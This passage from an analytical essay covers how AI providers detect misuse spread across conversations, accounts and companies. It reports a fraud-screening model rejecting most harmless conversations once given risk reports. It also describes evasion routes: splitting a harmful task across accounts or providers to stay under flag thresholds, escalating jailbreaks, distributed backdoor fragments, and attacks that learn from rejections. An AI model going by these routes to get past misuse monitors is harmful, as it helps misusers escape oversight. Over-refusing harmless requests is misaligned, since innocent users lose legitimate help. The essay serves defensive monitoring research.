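If 1,000 of the accounts belong to misusers, lowering *k* from five to four would catch about 115 more of them in time and leave most of the others with one piece fewer. It would also flag about 25,000 more innocent accounts. The 10% chance that an innocent user needs each piece is an average. A penetration tester might have a 50% chance of needing each one, and so a 23% chance of being flagged when *k* is five and a 50% chance when it is four.

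How much harm the flag prevents depends on which pieces the user already has. A flag at the sixth piece prevents nearly all of the harm if the seventh is the hard one, but even a flag at the second is too late if the hard piece came first and the rest are in any library. Counting pieces gives them all equal weight, so a provider that knows which step is hardest would do better to guard that step closely than to lower *k* for everyone.

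Raising *k* doesn't reliably protect innocent people if the provider then expands monitoring to make up for the missed cases. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) models a company that plants decoy files and controls in its systems and accuses an employee after two or three contacts with them. With everything else fixed, waiting for a third contact reduces both false accusations and real detections. But when the company added decoys or watched for longer until each rule caught at least 99% of malicious insiders, the three-contact rule falsely accused 22% of innocent employees in one scenario, compared with 14% for the two-contact rule.

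In other scenarios it accused none, because the researchers assumed that innocent employees never touch the same decoy three times. All these rates are assumed rather than measured in real employees. Still, a provider that raises *k* and then reads twice as much history could easily flag more innocent people than before. Mehrani and colleagues also found that acting on the first contact can do the least harm overall when undetected misuse is far more harmful than a false accusation.

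### What timing experiments have found

Most of the tests described so far scored early and late flags the same. Pramod and colleagues also recorded when the first flag came. In each harmful conversation, they marked a window from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the action that completes the goal. The monitor that caught 95.6% of harmful conversations raised its first flag inside the window in only 16.6% of them. The monitor with the best timing, which uses one model to quote suspicious passages and another to score the quotes, did so in 49.5%.

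Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. Many fell on preparatory steps, and one of the 21 that the researchers inspected came before anything harmful had happened. A provider trying to catch misuse might welcome a flag on the preparation, so the low scores partly reflect a strict definition of good timing. The monitors could also flag early because the test let them flag 10% of harmless conversations. They would probably flag later at a false-positive rate that a real provider could accept.

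*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied attacks that scatter fragments of a malicious payload among cooperating agents. With a 1% false-alarm rate on clean runs, its detector caught 99.5% of attacks, but it almost never raised the alarm before the first fragment appeared. Training it on incomplete runs moved the first alarm to the opening step, with a median of twelve steps left. Timing is easier here than in some other kinds of misuse, because the system itself assembles the fragments at the end of the run, and any alarm before then comes in time. Someone who combines a model's answers offline may already have enough of them when the alarm comes.

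Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation*, measured how early a model turns down a scam. A simulated scammer sends up to four messages, and after each one the model rejects the approach, asks a question or complies. In some runs the model also received structured background on the case, including how often the same organisation had appeared in other cases and a risk score from a separate network. (The model here is defending against a fraudster, not working for one, so the results carry over only loosely to misuse monitoring.)

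With the fullest background, the share of scams refused in the first round rose from 77.5% to 95%, and the average delay, which includes a penalty for scams never refused, fell from 1.61 rounds to 1.09. But the model also rejected 84% of harmless conversations, up from 36%. A model that refused every conversation in the first round would have a perfect delay of one round, so a shorter delay means little without the rejection rate for harmless conversations.

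In a larger test with Qwen 2.5, a small open model, the network gave harmless cases an average score of about 0.07 and fraudulent ones about 0.80. Qwen still rejected 87% to 89% of the harmless conversations that arrived with these low scores, so inaccurate scores don't explain the rejections. Shuffling the scores among the fraud cases hardly changed how early Qwen refused them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model reacted much more to the presence of a risk report than to its contents. Telling the model not to reject routine messages without direct evidence lowered the rejections in one test from 85% to 70%.

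In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) found that the first two turns of a conversation only weakly predicted whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed. They generated 7,525 attempts that escalate gradually, converted each message to a point in space, and used the path through those points to predict success. Their first classifier reached an AUROC of 0.99, almost entirely because failed attempts ran to the eight-turn limit while successful ones took 3.3 turns on average. When they cut every conversation to six turns, the AUROC fell to 0.70 at best. It was 0.61 using only the first two turns, while Llama Guard 4 did no better than chance using the first four.

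An AUROC of 0.61 after two turns is a real but weak signal, about as strong as the second row of the first table. Every conversation in the data was an attack, so the classifier never had to tell attackers from innocent users, as a provider would need it to. Keeping only the conversations that lasted six turns also removed nearly 90% of the successful attacks, including all the quick ones, for which an early warning would matter most.

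### History as the starting odds

A provider can combine a fast check on each exchange with a slower judgment of the account. The account's history can set the probability of misuse before the next message arrives, and the live classifier can then update that probability and block the reply if the result is too high. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev worked out the theory in the 1960s. Karunamuni and Zhang explain in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution* that the best rule under Shiryaev's assumptions is to raise the alarm as soon as the updated probability that a change has occurred passes a fixed level.

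Suppose a provider blocks replies when misuse is more likely than not. A message then gets a score that is 1,000 times more likely to come from a misuser than from an innocent user.

| | Ordinary account | Account with a suspicious history |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of misuse before the message | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Probability after the message | 1% | 91% |
| Result | Answered | Blocked |
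| Evidence needed to block (times likelier from a misuser) | about 100,000 | 99 |
| Messages needed at 0.5 information each | 23 | 9 |

The history alone would be far too weak to justify a ban, since 99 of every 100 accounts like the suspicious one are innocent. But using it to withhold a reply saves about 14 messages of waiting and can stop the harmful reply before delivery. If the suspicion is wrong, the user loses one answer but keeps the account. OpenAI similarly makes its models refuse more cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. Ozmen and Majumdar suggest using their early-warning score to adjust the sensitivity of content filters during a conversation.

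Jiang and colleagues' results are a reason to do the combining with arithmetic. If the provider instead put an account's risk report in the deciding model's prompt, a reassuring report might make refusals more likely. They propose supplying the background only when the risk score passes a threshold, but they haven't tested this.

As with the locksmith's questions, the calculation can still count the same evidence twice, for instance if the account history already includes the current conversation. If a provider also treated blocked replies as evidence, a bad history would lead to blocked replies, which would then make the history worse.

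Even when the probabilities are right, innocent people get unequal treatment. A strong classifier with a shift of three standard deviations and the same rule for blocking would refuse about one harmless message in 20 million from the ordinary account and one in 800 from the suspicious one. An innocent biologist in the suspicious group who sent 1,000 messages would have a 70% chance of at least one refusal, while a colleague with a less suspicious history could ask the same questions and get every answer. The biologist could rephrase the question, but the refusal would stem from months of earlier work and a score that the provider probably keeps secret.

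The same classifier would also miss more misuse from the ordinary account, stopping only 1% of its harmful messages, compared with 49% of those from the suspicious account. For the most dangerous subjects, a provider could block at a much lower probability, such as 0.1%. It would then refuse the message in the table whichever account sent it, which would treat the two users equally again but cause many more false alarms. History is therefore most useful for requests that are dangerous from some users but routine from others, and these are also the requests where honest professionals would notice the difference in treatment. A misuser can escape the stricter treatment by opening a new account, which starts with the ordinary odds and allows another 23 messages before the block.

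## Whether activity can be tied to one actor

A misuser who opens a new account starts with a clean history unless the provider links the new account to the old one. A provider can also mistakenly treat many unrelated people as one actor.

Both errors can be large. Suppose, as before, that a task has seven pieces, that a monitor flags any account that asks for five of them, and that an innocent user has a 10% chance of asking for each. The monitor never flags a misuser who gets four pieces through one account and three through another. An innocent user with their own account has about a 0.02% chance of being flagged, but an account shared by five such users has an 11% chance, and one shared by twenty has a 96% chance.

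### One actor with many accounts

Security researchers use the term "Sybil attack" for one actor posing as many. The largest that Anthropic has described were illicit distillation campaigns by companies copying Claude. Anthropic traced one campaign to Alibaba, which used two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests per account per day, which would look like ordinary use.

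Anthropic looks for such networks using metadata (information about an account or connection rather than the text) and signs of irregular activity. It tries to trace the accounts to one organisation so that it can act against them together. Its counts include only the accounts it linked, so they don't show how many it missed.

Anthropic's success against distillation networks is weak evidence that it could link the accounts of one careful person. Thousands of accounts opened by the same process, as in those networks, probably have a lot in common, but a person splitting up a task may need only two accounts, which could have nothing visible in common.

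A ban may also have little effect if the provider can't recognise the same actor later. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic connected the new activity to the old only after the operator had resumed work.

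### Many people behind one account

Anthropic also investigated an account that someone had used to draft a grant application about how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The account turned out to be a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A capability inventory for that account would combine pieces from different customers, though no single customer had them all. A monitor would also have to separate one customer's project from everyone else's messages.

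Resellers can cause both errors at once by spreading one customer's requests across many accounts and mixing several customers' requests in each account. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Honest applications create a milder version of the problem. A tutoring company may send thousands of students' questions through one API key. The provider can ask the company to attach a different code to each student's requests. This would separate the students' histories without revealing their names, but a dishonest reseller could invent the codes.

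When a key is stolen, the provider has to separate the thief's activity from the owner's within one account. Research on online advertising suggests that this is difficult. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) distinguishes abusive accounts, whose rightful owners break the rules, from compromised ones, which someone else has taken over. Confusing the two was the most frequent error for every method it tested. An AI provider that made this mistake might ban the victim instead of replacing the key.

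### What could join the records

Isak and Dressman suggest four identifiers that are harder to spread activity across than user IDs: payment methods, login tokens, network addresses and device fingerprints (sets of technical details, such as browser version and screen size, that together may distinguish one machine). They tested none of them, so the comparison below is based on how each identifier works, not on measured error rates.

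| Identifier | Coverage | When it splits one actor | When it merges different people | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User or organisation ID | Everything under one account | The actor opens another account | Shared logins, company keys, resellers | Low, since the provider already has it |
| Payment method | Paid accounts only | The actor uses several cards, or stolen ones | Family and company cards | Moderate |
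| Device fingerprint | Browsers and apps, but little traffic from customers' servers | The actor changes device | Shared or identically configured computers | High, since it can follow people across accounts |
| Network address | Almost all traffic | The actor changes network or uses a proxy | Offices, universities, mobile networks | Moderate, since it shows rough location |
| Behaviour or writing style | Accounts with enough activity | The actor changes tasks or tools | People using the same software or templates | High, since it may require reading the text |
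| Verified identity | Only accounts that have passed a check | The actor borrows or steals an identity | Staff of one verified company | Very high, since it ties conversations to a legal name |

Even very small error rates matter because there are so many pairs of accounts to compare. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs, so a rule that wrongly joined one pair in a billion would create 50,000 false links. False links can also form chains. If the provider joins A to B through a shared office network and B to C through a family card, it may treat all three as one person. Requiring two matching identifiers would reduce these errors but miss more real links.

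Behaviour can sometimes connect accounts when other identifiers don't. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) compares cryptocurrency wallets by testing how well their activity records compress together, since shared patterns make them compress better. The method found suspicious wallets with no financial link to known groups. It still worked on behaviour from a later period, but its top ten matches included fewer of the relevant wallets. The wallets were run by scripts, which repeat themselves more than people do. On an AI service, thousands of innocent customers also send similar requests because they use the same coding tool.

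Writing style can help with the opposite error. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that looks for sudden changes in a social media user's style, which may mean someone has sold or automated the account. A person who starts writing in a second language could produce a similar change.

A provider could limit the intrusion by looking at identities last. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) first uses combined outcomes to establish that something abnormal has happened, then checks which accounts took part. An AI provider could likewise look for a surge of nearly identical requests before examining anyone's payment card or device. This would work better for detecting distillation than for detecting a split task, because the few ordinary questions in a split task would hardly change the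 totals.

### What the cross-session studies assume

Isak and Dressman group sessions by a single user ID and assume that the attacker doesn't spread work over several accounts. Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace every question to the user who asked it, even across sessions. In Azarafrooz's test, each simulated agent had one complete log. The results therefore show how well the detectors work when each actor's activity has already been linked.

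If a third of misusers spread their work across accounts so that none reached the threshold, and Magnet caught 75% of the rest, who kept to one account, its overall recall would be 50%. Nobody has measured what share of real misusers spread their work this way, so the published recall can't be assumed to hold for all of a provider's misusers.

The assumption is reasonable for many actors. One account produced the articles for the fabricated news websites. Anthropic also describes an avian influenza researcher who registered with an auto-generated username but exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Hiding a name doesn't break up a history if the person keeps using the same account. Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 espionage campaign as evidence that banning accounts can disrupt an operation, although they acknowledge that Anthropic didn't say how the attackers divided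 their activity among accounts.

Liao and colleagues avoid part of the problem by keeping all users' questions in one store, so if someone split a task between two accounts with the same provider, both halves would be there. But the system could combine unrelated people's questions into what looks like a harmful project that none of them had planned. Even if the project were real, the provider would have to work out whose it was before banning anyone.

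### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers faced a similar problem with image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person hardly notices. An attacker who can't inspect the classifier usually has to submit many slightly different copies to find a change that works.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing each account's past pictures as compact lists of numbers. Their system compared each new picture with the 50 most similar stored ones and banned the account if it was too similar to them. They assumed that every new account required something, such as a valid credit card or phone number, and measured success by how many accounts an attack would use up. Two standard attacks needed averages of 288 and 6,377 accounts,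 and an attack designed to disguise the similarity still needed 97.

*Blacklight* (2020) criticised this design as vulnerable to a persistent attacker with multiple accounts. Its own system compared each picture with pictures from all users and rejected close matches without banning anyone.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) defeated both designs in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. Six attacks on the per-account system succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, using 2 to 21 accounts. Newer attacks needed far fewer pictures. Each account could submit about 50 before being banned, so an attack that took 1,063 pictures needed 21 accounts, while one that took 67 needed two.

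Opening more accounts didn't help against the shared store, so the researchers used its rejections to learn how different each new picture had to be. The best attacks' success rate rose from almost zero to almost 100%. Making *Blacklight*'s similarity rule stricter raised its false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

The lesson about accounts applies directly to language models. An attacker can use each account for a limited amount of activity before it is flagged, so the difficulty of an attack depends on how many accounts it needs. Flagging at the second piece instead of the fifth would force the attacker to use seven accounts instead of two, but it would also produce the 1.5 million false flags in the earlier example.

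Attackers on an AI service can learn something about a detection rule from an immediate refusal or ban. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggested delaying bans to reveal less, but on an AI service the delay could also let more harmful answers through.

The attack success rates don't transfer, because those image attacks depended on sending near-copies. They most resemble best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends many rewordings of one prompt, rather than a split task. We can therefore infer little from the image results about whether Magnet's inventory would withstand an attacker who adapts to it, but they are a good reason to test it against someone who can open new accounts and learn from each ban.

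### What one company cannot see

Even a provider that perfectly links an actor's activity on its own service can't see what the actor does elsewhere. An actor who gets four pieces from one provider and three from another would again stay below a threshold of five at both. The actor could also run an open model privately, leaving no record with any provider. Isak and Dressman expect attacks to succeed more often if the attacker sends each piece to the model least likely to refuse it, but they didn't test this.

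Real operations already divide work between companies. A China-based studio behind more than 20 dating apps used Claude to run over 4,700 fake personas, another company's model to suggest replies for paid workers, and an image model to make profile pictures. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the scheme. The virology platform's developer added a system that sent a competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. The most suspicious requests would then appear only in the competitor's records, which would lack the rest of the work.

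AI companies shared some information in 2026. Anthropic passed its findings about the virology platform to the affected AI companies and to governments, and told other companies how the dating-app studio had used their models. It also published some of the network addresses and web domains involved so that others could search for them. Anthropic shared this information after it had investigated. Sharing at that stage helps another company find a known operation, but not one that looks harmless to each company separately.

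To catch the second kind, companies would have to compare activity before any of them was sure of misuse. They could exchange warnings with coded versions of card numbers or device fingerprints, without exchanging conversations. But wrongful flags would spread too. If three companies each wrongly flagged 1% of innocent users, independently, and all acted on one another's flags, an innocent person who used all three would have about a 3% chance of losing access to all of them. Sharing leads for each company to check against its own records would be safer than sharing bans.

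### Identity checks like those at banks

American and European laws require banks to identify their customers. Brown and colleagues suggest that AI providers could use these checks to establish where an account came from, or could themselves demand stronger proof of identity or payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes giving each person at most one basic credential and tying all that person's AI agents to it, so that others could tell when several agents had the same owner.

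The main argument for such checks is that they make new accounts expensive, but this would deter mass abuse much more than it would deter splitting a task across accounts. If each verified identity cost a misuser $100, a pool of 5,000 accounts would cost $500,000, but the two accounts in the example would cost $200. To stop the misuser with two accounts, the provider would have to recognise that both belonged to the same person, and borrowed identities would prevent that.

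Criminals also get past identity checks. One group that Anthropic investigated used automation to get past them at online exchanges and marketplaces, and took over sessions that real people had verified. Checking a company's identity doesn't show which employee sent a request.

Most of the people harmed by identity checks would be innocent. Tying conversations to passports would make a leak or a court order much more damaging, and would exclude people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. A separate organisation could confirm that each customer was a different person without giving the AI company their names, though customers could still lend or sell their credentials.

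Anthropic currently asks for identification when it detects signs such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail the check. This spares most users the check, but it can't link accounts that never looked suspicious. Anthropic wants stronger verification for advanced biology, where it believes only trusted users should have access to the most capable models. Identity there matters for deciding access as well as for linking accounts. The researchers in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and it doesn't claim that they meant harm. The virology platform worried Anthropic partly because a military institute was due to carry out the research, which a check of someone's name alone would not reveal.
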